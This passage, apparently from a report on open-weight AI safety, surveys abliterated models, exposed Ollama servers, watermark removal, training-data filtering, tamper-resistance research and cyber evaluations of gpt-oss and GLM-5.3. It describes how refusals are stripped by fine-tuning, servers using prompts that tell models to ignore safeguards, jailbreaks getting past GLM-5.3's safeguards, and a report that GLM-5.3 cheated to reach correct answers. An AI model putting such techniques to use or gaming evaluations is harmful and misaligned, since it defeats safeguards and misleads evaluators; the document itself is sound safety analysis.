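More recent counts suggest continued growth. In May 2026, Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* counted over 6,000 "abliterated" models on Hugging Face, up from about 600 in 2024. "Abliterated" is a common label for models edited so that they no longer refuse requests. By October, CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* put the number above 8,000. These figures come from a single search term, so they don't show that the total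 has stayed near Sokhansanj's 8,608.

### Rented servers and hardware sales

The largest open models are easier to oversee than small ones because few people own a machine that can run them. Sokhansanj argues that data centres are easier to oversee because they need heavy investment and a physical site. A data centre's owner also knows who rents the servers, how many chips they use and for how long, and can cut a customer off.

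It is much harder for a cloud company to see what a customer is computing, because the same chips can run a language model, a weather simulation or film effects. To tell them apart, the company would have to inspect the customer's software or data, which business customers usually don't allow. Investigators can therefore use billing records to identify a suspicious customer, but the records are weak evidence of what the customer did.

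Companies that host models for others have more control because they choose which models to offer. On 3 October 2025, Sokhansanj checked OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many hosts, and found one uncensored model among 529. There was clearly some demand for uncensored models on Hugging Face, so hosts probably avoid them for legal or reputational reasons. People who want an uncensored model must usually run it themselves, on their own machine or a rented one.

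Sales records can show who has hardware capable of running a model, but not which of those people run one. An order for a server with eight data-centre chips is unusual enough to attract attention, but a gaming card or a laptop with plenty of memory is an ordinary purchase, and most buyers want it for something else. Second-hand sales and the millions of machines already in use make these records even less useful.

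### Servers left open to the internet

Some private use becomes visible by accident. Ollama, a common program for running models at home, normally accepts requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the internet. *Ollama in the Wild* (2026) points out that Ollama has no built-in check on who is connecting, so anyone who finds an open server can use its models, add new ones or delete them.

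Security researchers at SentinelLABS counted these servers with Censys, a company that scans the internet. Their scans recorded 175,108 different hosts in 130 countries over 293 days, according to SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*. A little over 30 per cent of the hosts were in China (The Hacker News, 2026).

The scans found 36 per cent of the hosts only once, while a core of about 23,000 produced most of the observations. Home internet connections often change address, so the total may count some machines more than once. The core is a better guide to how many open servers are in regular use.

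The scans are some of the best direct evidence of what people run on their own systems:

- Llama, Qwen2 and Gemma2 were the most common model families.
- Models with 8 to 14 billion weights were the most common size, on 26 per cent of hosts.
- Of all the quantized and unquantized formats observed, 72 per cent used 4 bits per weight.
- Reasoning models were present on 26 per cent of hosts.
- At least 201 hosts used standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards.

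The last figure is about 0.1 per cent of hosts, though SentinelLABS could count only the instructions that a server revealed. The scans recorded which models were available, but not what users asked them. Researchers also cannot use the total to estimate all local use, because a correctly configured home computer does not show up in a scan.

Open servers make misuse harder to trace, because a stranger can use somebody else's machine to write spam or phishing messages, and the trail then leads to the machine's owner. Almost half of the hosts advertised support for tools, which may also let a stranger use the model to run code or contact other systems.

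Large cloud companies held 32 per cent of the hosts, and home and telecom networks held another 32 per cent. A cloud company can disconnect an open server, but there may be nobody with the authority to disconnect one in a private home. SentinelLABS could not classify the network type of 16 to 19 per cent of hosts, depending on the method.

### Why a release cannot be recalled

Weights are ordinary files, and every copy works as well as the original. Once people download a model, copies remain on their disks, on company servers and on mirror sites, which offer the same files. The developer can delete its own copy and change the licence for future versions, but it has no technical means of deleting other people's copies.

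Recalling a model is even harder because users publish quantized, fine-tuned and merged versions under new names. A hub can recognise an exact copy by its checksum, a short code computed from a file's contents, but changing even one weight produces a different checksum. A smaller model distilled from the original may contain none of its weights.

Faults are also hard to correct on private machines. A developer that finds one can publish a better version, but users have to install it, and some would probably never hear about it. SentinelLABS found the same 4-bit format on 48 per cent of hosts and warns that a flaw in a common format could affect many systems at once.

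How quickly a model spreads depends on its size. Someone with a 100 megabit per second connection can download the 4-bit version of Phi-4-reasoning, which is 7 GB, in just over 9 minutes. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 would be 4.8 TB at 16 bits and take more than four days to download on the same connection. Data centres have much faster connections, so a model's size would slow down individuals more than companies.

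Quickly withdrawing a flagship model could prevent many private users from obtaining it, but removing a small model after its first day would achieve much less.

### What removal from a hub achieves

A hub can still make a model harder to find and download by removing its files, because many people rely on the hub's search page and on programs that download from it automatically. Closing the few accounts that supply most of the modified models would disrupt distribution for a while, but others could then upload their copies again, on the same hub or elsewhere.

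MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that this disruption is worthwhile. The AI reporter Tony Peng says that weights spread around the world within minutes and that a ban would stop only law-abiding Americans. MacCarthy replies that people usually need a hub to download the weights or a cloud company to run them, and that American law can reach both. He expects a ban to push dangerous models underground, where ordinary companies would not want to use them.

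MacCarthy's argument is convincing for flagship models and businesses, which have reputations and contracts to protect. It is weaker for a determined person with a gaming graphics card, who doesn't need a cloud company and only has to find the model file once. He concedes that hosts and customers outside the United States are the main difficulty, and he wants to cooperate with China to deal with them.

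Removing modified models from Hugging Face could also push people to share them privately. That would make the models harder to find, but it would also make them harder to count, since much of what researchers know about their spread comes from Hugging Face's records.

In September 2026, Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, confirmed that it had agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. Estrada (2026) calculates that this is about 86 times Hugging Face's annual revenue and concludes that Nvidia is paying for Hugging Face's central position in open-source AI. The companies expect to complete the deal in the first half of 2027, according to The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Reaches $11.9 Billion Deal to Acquire AI Platform Hugging Face* (2026). The lower figure in that title excludes about $1 billion to retain employees.

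Nvidia, the hub's new owner, has promised to keep it open to everyone and compatible with rival chips. It also has good commercial reasons to keep models easy to download, since people need hardware to run them. The Energy Mag reports that Nvidia lists government restrictions on open-source AI and on Chinese models as a business risk. Nvidia is therefore unlikely to restrict strong open models unless a government requires it.

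Hugging Face also runs applications on its own servers, in a section called Spaces, where it could screen requests as any host can, but it does not always do so. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* found almost no safeguards there against creating sexual images of people without their consent. That investigation concerned image models, but Hugging Face could also screen text requests in Spaces.

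### Privacy as a reason for local use

The lack of monitoring is a main reason people with legitimate work choose local models. Sokhansanj cites researchers who used them to remove patients' names and other identifying details from radiology reports. Lawyers have a similar need, because a hosted service may log confidential conversations with clients, which a court might then decide are no longer protected. Political activists may worry that a company or a state will read their prompts.

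Local use also protects people from a provider's decisions. A provider can raise its prices, withdraw a model or refuse a legitimate question because its filter is too broad, but a user with a copy of the weights can keep using the same model for years.

Any system that checked prompts on private machines would also have to read patient records and legal advice. It would have to be installed on every capable computer, and users who wanted to misuse a model would have the strongest reason to remove it. For small models, monitoring would place a heavy burden on lawful users, with doubtful benefit.

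Hosted services face a milder form of this conflict, because a host that offers strong privacy is less able to investigate. Some business customers insist that the host store none of their data, and the chikungunya platform used such an arrangement to hide its users' conversations.

### Watermarks, fingerprints and hardware controls

A watermark is a statistical pattern that software hides in a model's output. In one common method, the software uses the previous token to divide the vocabulary into two random halves and then makes the tokens in one half slightly more likely. A reader notices nothing. Someone who knows the rule can repeat the division for each token and count how many come from the favoured half:

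z = (g − T ÷ 2) ÷ √(T ÷ 4)

Here T is the number of tokens and g is the number from the favoured half. If 140 of 200 tokens come from that half, z is 40 ÷ √50, or about 5.7. Text without the watermark would score that high about once in 100 million cases.

Watermarking works well for a hosted model because the host runs the software that picks each token. On a private machine, the user runs that software and can replace it with a version that adds no watermark. A developer can instead train the weights to produce the watermark, but further fine-tuning may weaken it, and rewriting or translating the text can remove it. Even an intact watermark identifies only the model, not the user, since everyone who downloads the weights gets the same one.

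A fingerprint identifies a model, even after the model has been changed. The developer might train the model to give an odd answer to a secret phrase, or compare the weights of a suspected copy with those of the original. Fingerprints could improve the statistics on derived models, because Sokhansanj had to infer each model's family from its name, tags and settings, and some makers conceal where their model came from. A hub or host could also use fingerprints to recognise a banned model under a new name. But an investigator needs the file or a way to prompt the model, so fingerprints do not help find a model on a disconnected computer.

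Casper and colleagues list tracing methods and the monitoring of open models among the field's unsolved technical problems. The main goal is to understand how models spread and what effects they have, which is more realistic than identifying individual users.

Hardware controls could, for example, block a chip from running weights that lack an approved digital signature. Each fine-tuned or quantized version would then need its own approval, which would end much of the freedom that makes open weights useful. Older chips would lack this control. Disguised models would also be hard for a chip to recognise, because their calculations are much the same as those in other software.

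A developer could also encrypt the weights so that only a protected part of the processor can read them, and so keep some control over a model that runs on a customer's machine. This might suit companies that want to sell models for private use, but the model would no longer be open-weight, since the user could not inspect or change it.

Controls on data-centre chips are more practical. Few companies make these chips, and a flagship open-weight model needs many at once, so manufacturers could record who buys them or build in a way to check their location. Such measures would not cover models that fit on a gaming card.

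## What happens to built-in safeguards after the weights are released

A developer cannot supervise a model on somebody else's computer, so any lasting protection has to be in the weights. The main safeguards differ in how well they survive release:

| Safeguard | How it works | What someone with the weights can do |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful requests but leaves its knowledge in place | Change the weights so that the model complies |
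| Filters beside the model | Separate software screens requests and answers | Leave the filters out |
| Filtered training data | The developer removes dangerous material before training, so the model does not learn it | Teach the model the missing material or supply it in the prompt |

Users can simply leave out only the filters, because the effects of the other two safeguards come with the weights.

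### Refusal training

Developers use refusal training to teach a model to decline harmful requests. This changes how the model tends to respond, but what it learned in pre-training remains in its weights. People can remove the refusals cheaply and with little loss of the model's ability.

After a model's weights are released, refusals can still discourage casual misuse and spare ordinary users some harmful answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. *Deep Ignorance*, a blog post from the non-profit research group EleutherAI, argues that refusal training and input filters can plausibly work only when people use a model through a service that the developer monitors. That is true for determined attackers but too pessimistic about other users.

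Refusals can also weaken by accident. Tse, Galeev and colleagues warn in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets can erode a model's safeguards. A clinic that fine-tunes a local model on its own letters could therefore make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. The developer's safety tests apply to the original model, so the clinic would have to test its own version.

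### What the developers report

Few developers of open models say much about safeguards that could keep working after release. Casper and colleagues read the technical reports of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025 and looked for five practices: choosing training data for safety, training models to resist tampering, testing tampered versions, releasing in stages, and making models traceable. Six reports mentioned choosing training data for safety. Only OpenAI reported tests of tampered versions, for gpt-oss, and none of the reports mentioned the other three practices.

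The survey found one to three sentences about safer training data for Qwen3 and nothing about the other four practices. Casper and colleagues point out that this does not prove Alibaba did nothing else. Alibaba has also released Qwen3Guard, a set of separate filter models, which the survey left out because users can switch such filters off.

The survey found none of the five practices in the report on DeepSeek-R1. It did not cover DeepSeek-Prover-V2, but that model's paper also reports no refusal training or misuse tests.

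Microsoft gives the fullest account of safety training among the three releases of April 2025. Abdin and colleagues collected safety prompts, added detailed guidelines on topics such as security, sensitive subjects and respectful behaviour, and had o3-mini answer the prompts. They then removed the guidelines and trained Phi-4-reasoning on the prompts and answers, so that it would learn to follow the guidelines without being given them.

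The model also learned some of the guidelines' wording and often repeats versions of it in its chain of thought. Abdin and colleagues call the effect on safety an open research question, particularly for open models, whose users can read everything the model writes.

Microsoft's team chose the finished Phi-4 as its starting point because it did slightly better on safety measures than a version from before its final training. The two versions led to about the same reasoning ability.

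The reinforcement learning for Phi-4-reasoning-plus used only mathematics, yet it changed how the model judged offensive language. On Toxigen, which tests whether a model can recognise toxic statements, accuracy on toxic examples fell from 86.7 to 77.3 per cent, while accuracy on neutral ones rose from 84.7 to 90.5 per cent. The average fell by less than 2 points, so the model mainly became less likely to label statements toxic. Toxigen does not measure refusals, but the result shows why developers should repeat safety tests even after training on an unrelated subject.

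### Training on filtered data

Filtering the training data could give stronger protection, because a model cannot reveal dangerous knowledge it never acquired. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion weights, a typical size for home use, and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on unfiltered text and others on text from which they had removed material related to biological weapons.

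The full filter had two steps:

1. A program searched each document for words on a list, such as "pathogen". About 92 per cent of documents contained fewer than two of these words and passed without further checks.
2. A small language model read the remaining documents and estimated how likely each was to contain unwanted material. The program deleted those above a set threshold.

The strictest version skipped the second step and deleted every document the word list flagged. It removed 8.4 per cent of documents from the main phase of pre-training and 9.4 per cent from the final phase, including many harmless ones. Filtering takes little computing compared with training. The full process took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips, and the second step used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed to train a model.

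O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology that is related to weapons but not very dangerous itself. The unfiltered model answered about half the questions correctly, compared with the quarter expected from guessing. The filtered models scored lower, and they did no better than chance on a version of the test that does not show the four answers side by side, which makes it harder to guess from the wording.

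Filtering caused no visible loss in general knowledge, common sense or language skills, but O'Brien and colleagues claim this only for subjects unrelated to the filtered material. A biology student might still notice gaps in the model's knowledge, especially with the strictest filter.

### How long the protection lasts

The researchers then tried to undo the protection by training the models further on the kind of biology texts they had removed. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by the best earlier methods, which developers apply after pre-training.

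Filtering also survived harmless fine-tuning. When O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on Wikipedia articles, the filtered models learned no more about the dangerous topics. The same training quickly disabled circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal calculations when a forbidden topic comes up. Filtering is therefore much less likely than circuit breaking to fail by accident when people adapt models at home or at work.

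It is less clear how much this filtering would hinder an attacker. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05 per cent of each model's pre-training data, which O'Brien and colleagues concede is not very much. Anyone who can run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more at little extra cost.

The main obstacle for an attacker is expected to be finding good training material. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly dangerous material would probably take more expertise to assemble. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether this is a real barrier, and nobody has measured how much work an attacker would need to do.

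Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the resistance result may reflect how O'Brien's team ran the test rather than the missing knowledge. However, their conclusion covers only a few runs with a limited training budget.

Filtered models know less about the removed subject when released, and in the original tests they took longer to learn it. Casper's statement in a University of Oxford press release that the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities" goes further than this evidence.

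### When the information is in the prompt

Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 biology questions based on summaries of scientific papers, then tested models on them with and without the relevant summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they had the summary. This is a serious gap for local use because a home user can connect a model to a search engine or a folder of documents.

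Circuit breaking helped, because filtered models that had it often failed to use the summary even when it contained the answer. Combining filtering with circuit breaking protected better than either alone, but none of the defences held when the researchers both trained a model further and put the information in the prompt.

The test probably makes the gap look larger than it would be in practice, since each summary contained the answer to its question. In real work, the user or model would have to find the right documents, judge which are reliable and combine them. Human experts search more effectively than beginners, and Casper and colleagues suggest that the same may apply to models, though they know of no direct test in large models.

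O'Brien and colleagues also tested only one kind of dangerous knowledge, mostly with multiple-choice questions, on models that had not been trained as assistants. A reasoning model such as Qwen3-8B might make better use of supplied documents or work out missing steps by itself.

### Why hacking is harder to filter than biology

Filtering training data works best when the dangerous knowledge consists of precise facts from a small share of documents, as is the case for much of the biology relevant to weapons. A developer can remove many papers on dangerous viruses, and the model will still be able to write letters, solve equations and program.

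Hacking overlaps much more with ordinary work. To repair a security flaw, a programmer has to recognise it and understand how somebody could exploit it, and much of that knowledge also helps an attacker. A filter that removed everything useful for hacking would also remove documentation, bug reports and a lot of ordinary code, which would make the model a poor programming assistant. Casper and colleagues list offensive and defensive security among the abilities that may be too closely connected for filtering to separate.

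Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that most failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss in hacking tests came from general weaknesses. The model managed time badly, misused tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Developers want to correct these weaknesses in any agent, so progress on ordinary tasks will probably improve models' hacking ability too.

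Filtering training data also does little to prevent bad behaviour that needs no special knowledge, such as insulting someone. O'Brien and colleagues examined models from another team that had filtered out toxic and other harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to turn towards harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones. A model may even need to have seen abuse in training to recognise and avoid it.

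Even in biology, the details of the filter matter. OpenAI filtered dangerous biology text from the training data for gpt-oss and cut several biology datasets roughly in half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with OpenAI's o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been reduced in this way. They expected o4-mini to do better in biology, but the two performed about equally. This result does not contradict *Deep Ignorance*, where the filter removed every document it caught, because halving a dataset leaves a model many chances to learn the same fact. But it does show that a developer's statement that it "filtered the data" gives little information about how well the filter works.

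### Training models to resist tampering

Some researchers try to make a finished model resist harmful changes instead of filtering its training data. In one common approach, they simulate attacks during training and adjust the weights to make the attacks less effective. In another, called unlearning, they train the model to lose particular knowledge. In both cases, they want to make harmful changes slow and expensive, since enough training on enough data can undo any safeguard.

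The results so far are disappointing. Papers that introduce these defences often report that the defences survive fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attacked them, even the best lasted only a few hundred steps. Stronger defences also tended to make the models less knowledgeable or fluent. A likely reason the defences fail so quickly is that they mostly hide knowledge without deleting it.

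A defence that holds against the attack its inventors had in mind can fail against a slightly different one, so independent tests matter. *TamperBench* (Hossain, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, some with added defences, against nine kinds of tampering. It tried a range of settings for each pair of model and attack, as a patient attacker would. Current defences added after pre-training largely failed.

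*TamperTest*, another test framework from 2026, tracks a model's safety and ability throughout an attack and combines the results into one score, which makes partial protections easier to compare. Most studies measure safety only before and after the attack. If one model became unsafe after 50 steps and another after 900, a test at step 1,000 would rate them the same, although the second took 18 times as many steps to break.

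Even partial protection could be useful if it raised an attacker's costs enough. But fine-tuning a 4-billion-weight model takes far less computing than fine-tuning a flagship, so the same number of extra steps costs an attacker much less. Tse and colleagues expect misuse of the largest open models to be concentrated among well-resourced groups because those models are expensive to fine-tune. Cost does little to protect small models from misuse, and their danger is limited mainly by their lower capability.

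### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Since safeguards in the weights are unreliable, a developer can test how dangerous the model will be once attackers remove them. OpenAI did this before it released gpt-oss. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had published such a test.

Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker who had machine-learning expertise, good data and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's own training methods on the 120-billion-weight version to make variants that no longer refused, then tried to maximise the variants' ability in biology and hacking. They did not release them.

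Under OpenAI's internal rules, a model reaches the "High" level of danger in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. For comparison, the team used OpenAI's o3, which was below that level, and the open-weight models DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.

In biology, the extra training raised scores substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing and partly because it became more capable. The model still scored below o3 on three of OpenAI's four tests and one point above it on the fourth. It remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek-R1 with web access.

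The extra training barely improved the model's hacking. The original version never refused in these tests, so refusals had not been limiting its performance. On professional-level security puzzles, the improvement was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, where an attack takes many connected steps, every model failed completely without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75 per cent of the professional set. An attacker could make that many attempts on a copy of a program at home, but would probably be noticed doing so on a live system.

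OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either area. OpenAI also found that another open model already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss on most biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release it.

### What a worst-case test can show

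Testing a model after extra training gives much better evidence of what it can do than testing whether the released version refuses. On one set of questions about biological threats, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it would not answer, but after extra training it scored above the human experts, so a developer that tested only the released version would have learned almost nothing about what the model could do.

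The test still cannot establish an upper limit on what attackers could make the model do. Wallace and colleagues worked with small training sets and fairly simple tools, and did not try training the model on the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. Attackers can also use methods invented after the release, which the developer could not test before deciding to release the model.

OpenAI gave only its own model the extra training, so its comparison with other open models probably understates what those models could do after tampering. This bias makes the added risk from gpt-oss look larger than it was, which works against OpenAI's case for release.

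Comparing each release only with existing models can also hide a gradual rise in danger. If each new model scores 3 points higher than the last, no single release looks important, but ten releases add 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of risk. They warn that if progress continues at a similar pace, even small open models could reach the High level.

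Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, object that OpenAI judged the model by its own rules and without outside oversight. The criticism is fair of the decision itself, but SecureBio took part in the testing and other outside groups commented on the work. They also note that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests. OpenAI, by contrast, published enough for outsiders to criticise its work.

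The cost of such a test is an obstacle for small developers. A university group that fine-tunes an 8-billion-parameter model cannot spend a million dollars attacking it. The group could rely on the original developer's results if there were any, but would still have to consider whether its own training had added a dangerous skill.

### Filters that people choose to run

Developers have started to release filters that users can add to open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral that screens text and images. Operators write its rules in ordinary language, so a school and a hospital can block different things. Mistral claims Shieldstral performs as well as filters seven times its size.

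Such a filter works well when one person runs the model and another uses it. If a school installs Shieldstral on its server, pupils who use the model through the school's website cannot turn the filter off. It can also help someone who uses a chatbot alone and wants to avoid certain material. It does nothing against someone who runs a model to misuse it, because that person will not install the filter.

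A filter also takes up memory, which may be scarce on a laptop that is already running another model. For reasoning models, the operator has to decide whether to screen the chain of thought. If the user can read the reasoning, harmful details in it will get past a filter that checks only final answers.

Model makers could include a filter in the standard download and turn it on by default. Many people never change default settings, so this might protect more users than a better filter they have to find and install themselves.

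### Open problems for small local models

Casper and colleagues list 16 unsolved technical problems for open-weight models in general. They do not rank them by model size, but some matter much more than others for a model on a home computer:

| Area | Open problems | Relevance to small local models |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Which harms filtering can prevent; how to filter across languages, media and model sizes; what models can infer from harmless data | High, because the protection comes with the weights |
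| Protection in the weights | Better unlearning; changing a model's beliefs; resisting harmful information from outside | High, because nobody else supervises the model |
| Tests of modified models | Common test methods; which changes to test; which attacks and defences matter; how to test thousands of models | High, because people constantly modify small models |
| Staged release | Protecting the hidden part of a divided model; making divided models faster; locking models to hardware or encrypting them | Low, because these methods limit independent use |
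| Tracing | Durable watermarks; working out a model's ancestry; proving how a developer trained it | Moderate, mainly for hubs and researchers |

Quantization can weaken safeguards, and most home users run quantized models, so a developer that tests only the 16-bit version has not tested what these people use. Checking the popular 4-bit versions before release would take much less work than a full worst-case test.

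Filtering may be more promising for small models than for large ones, because larger models may learn a fact from fewer examples. A filter that works at 7 billion weights could fail at 700 billion. But many small models are trained on the output of larger ones, so a developer would have to filter that output as well as the ordinary training text.

A more unusual idea is for developers to teach a model false information about a dangerous procedure, so that an attacker who removed its refusals would get instructions that do not work. Current methods do not do this reliably, and the false beliefs can spread to related subjects. A chemist could then get wrong safety advice and have the kind of accident the developer wanted to prevent.

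Testing thousands of modified models may be the hardest of these problems to organise. New versions appear every day, many from individuals with no budget for safety work, and each could behave differently from the model it was based on. Hubs could run a short automatic test on every upload and a longer one on the most popular models. Tests that include tampering take much more computing power, because the tester has to train each model further before measuring it.

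Casper and colleagues also point out that companies have little commercial reason to develop safeguards for open models. The work may fail, and even a good defence will resist only a limited amount of tampering. Much of the progress may therefore have to come from universities, non-profits and governments. *Deep Ignorance*, for example, came from researchers at EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, who published their models so that others could test the results.

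## What tests and incidents show about misuse

In simulated hacking tests during 2026, the best open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. There is much less evidence on whether anyone has used an open model to do harm they couldn't otherwise have done. Almost all the careful testing covers models too large for a home computer.

### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. A model that explains how to pick a lock adds almost nothing if a search engine finds the same explanation in a minute. To measure marginal risk, a study would give similar groups of people the same task under three conditions:

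- with existing tools, such as search engines, textbooks and ordinary security software
- with a closed model as its company offers it to the public, filters included
- with the open model, including versions that no longer refuse.

The basic measure is then:

marginal effect = success rate with the open model − success rate with the best available alternative

Suppose 10 of 100 people succeed at a task with a search engine, 14 with a closed model and 18 with the open one. The open model adds 8 percentage points compared with the search engine, but only 4 if people could have used the closed model. The result also depends on who takes part, since an expert may succeed with all three tools and a beginner with none.

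Even a complete study of this kind would measure only part of the risk, which also depends on how many people would attempt misuse, how much damage a successful attempt would do, and how much the same model helps defenders.

None of the main studies makes all three comparisons. The cyber evaluations compare open models with closed ones but don't involve groups of human attackers. The main laboratory trial in biology compares people who had AI help with people who had only the internet but doesn't separate open models from closed ones.

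### How far open models trail in hacking

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the clearest public estimate of the gap in hacking ability between leading open-weight models and the frontier, based on two kinds of test.

The first test was a set of 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. They ranged from 18 tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience to 8 that normally require more than ten years of security experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models of February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude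 Opus 4.5, a model five months older.

The second kind of test was a simulated attack on a company network. The main simulation has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled. On average, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not among the best closed models at hacking even when it was new. Two newer closed models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly finished the attack, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

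AISI puts less weight on the seven-month figure because it is based on only a few simulated networks. A model that stalls may lack hacking skill or may have lost track of a long plan. The networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a good result does not show that the model could break into a well-defended company.

Through most of 2025, the institute measured a lag of 6 to 10 months, so the lag seems to have shortened. But the new range comes from only two open models, and the 2025 figures come from internal tests with few published details.

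The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result for GLM-5.2 with different tests. In its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model's overall cyber capability was close to that of Opus 4.6, which again implies a lag of four months. CAISI combines several benchmarks into one scale by jointly estimating each task's difficulty and each model's ability. A gain of 400 points on that scale multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance to about 91 per cent.

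The table shows scores on the two main benchmarks. ExploitBench gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack. CTF-Archive is a set of 285 difficult security puzzles.

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | – | 32% (estimated) |
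| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models from four months earlier, but closed models had improved so quickly that it was still far behind the best ones of its own time.

Moonshot's open model Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench in a joint evaluation by CAISI and the British institute, CAISI reported. It scored higher than GLM-5.2, but the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent, according to The Decoder.

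### The tests of GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, two months after GLM-5.2, and is the most capable at hacking of any publicly tested open-weight model. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, attributes the whole improvement to further training on the same base model. It reports that GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on exploitation benchmarks, and that its cyber capability grew faster than Z.ai had expected. This fits OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, which had suggested that hacking ability would grow as models became better at long tasks in general.

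CAISI's assessment, published on 17 September, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind the American frontier on its combined cyber benchmarks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026). Some of the American models in that comparison were available only to vetted users, while anyone could download GLM-5.3.

Anthropic published its own tests twelve days later in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which compares GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because of its skill at building attacks. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) in 50 of 410 attempts (12.2 per cent), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (13.7 per cent). With this many attempts, chance could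 easily produce a difference of 1.5 points, so the test does not show that either model is better.

These percentages are much lower than CAISI's score of 57.2 per cent for Mythos Preview on the same benchmark because Anthropic counts only complete exploits, while CAISI also gives credit for partial progress.

Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* also reports results from a second benchmark, which Anthropic developed and keeps internal. GLM-5.3 took full control of a program's execution in 4 of 100 tasks and Mythos Preview in 6, while Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. The gap of two tasks between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview is too small to be meaningful. The zero scores that Kumari lists for GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are more informative, because they show that GLM-5.3 could do something the best closed models of February could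 not.

Anthropic also had security researchers work with the model on real software in an isolated environment. In one session, GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into a working exploit over a day, with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers. The smaller GLM-5.3-Flash built an exploit from two publicly known flaws in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. This would have cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.

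These sessions are individual demonstrations by professionals who knew what to ask for and could recognise a promising result. They suggest that an expert can save a lot of time, but they do not show how well a beginner would do or how many similar sessions would fail.

Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of their simulated tests. None of these techniques worked on the safeguarded Claude models.

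In a third evaluation, Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave GLM-5.3 a set of 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents, each with many dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. This was the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model.

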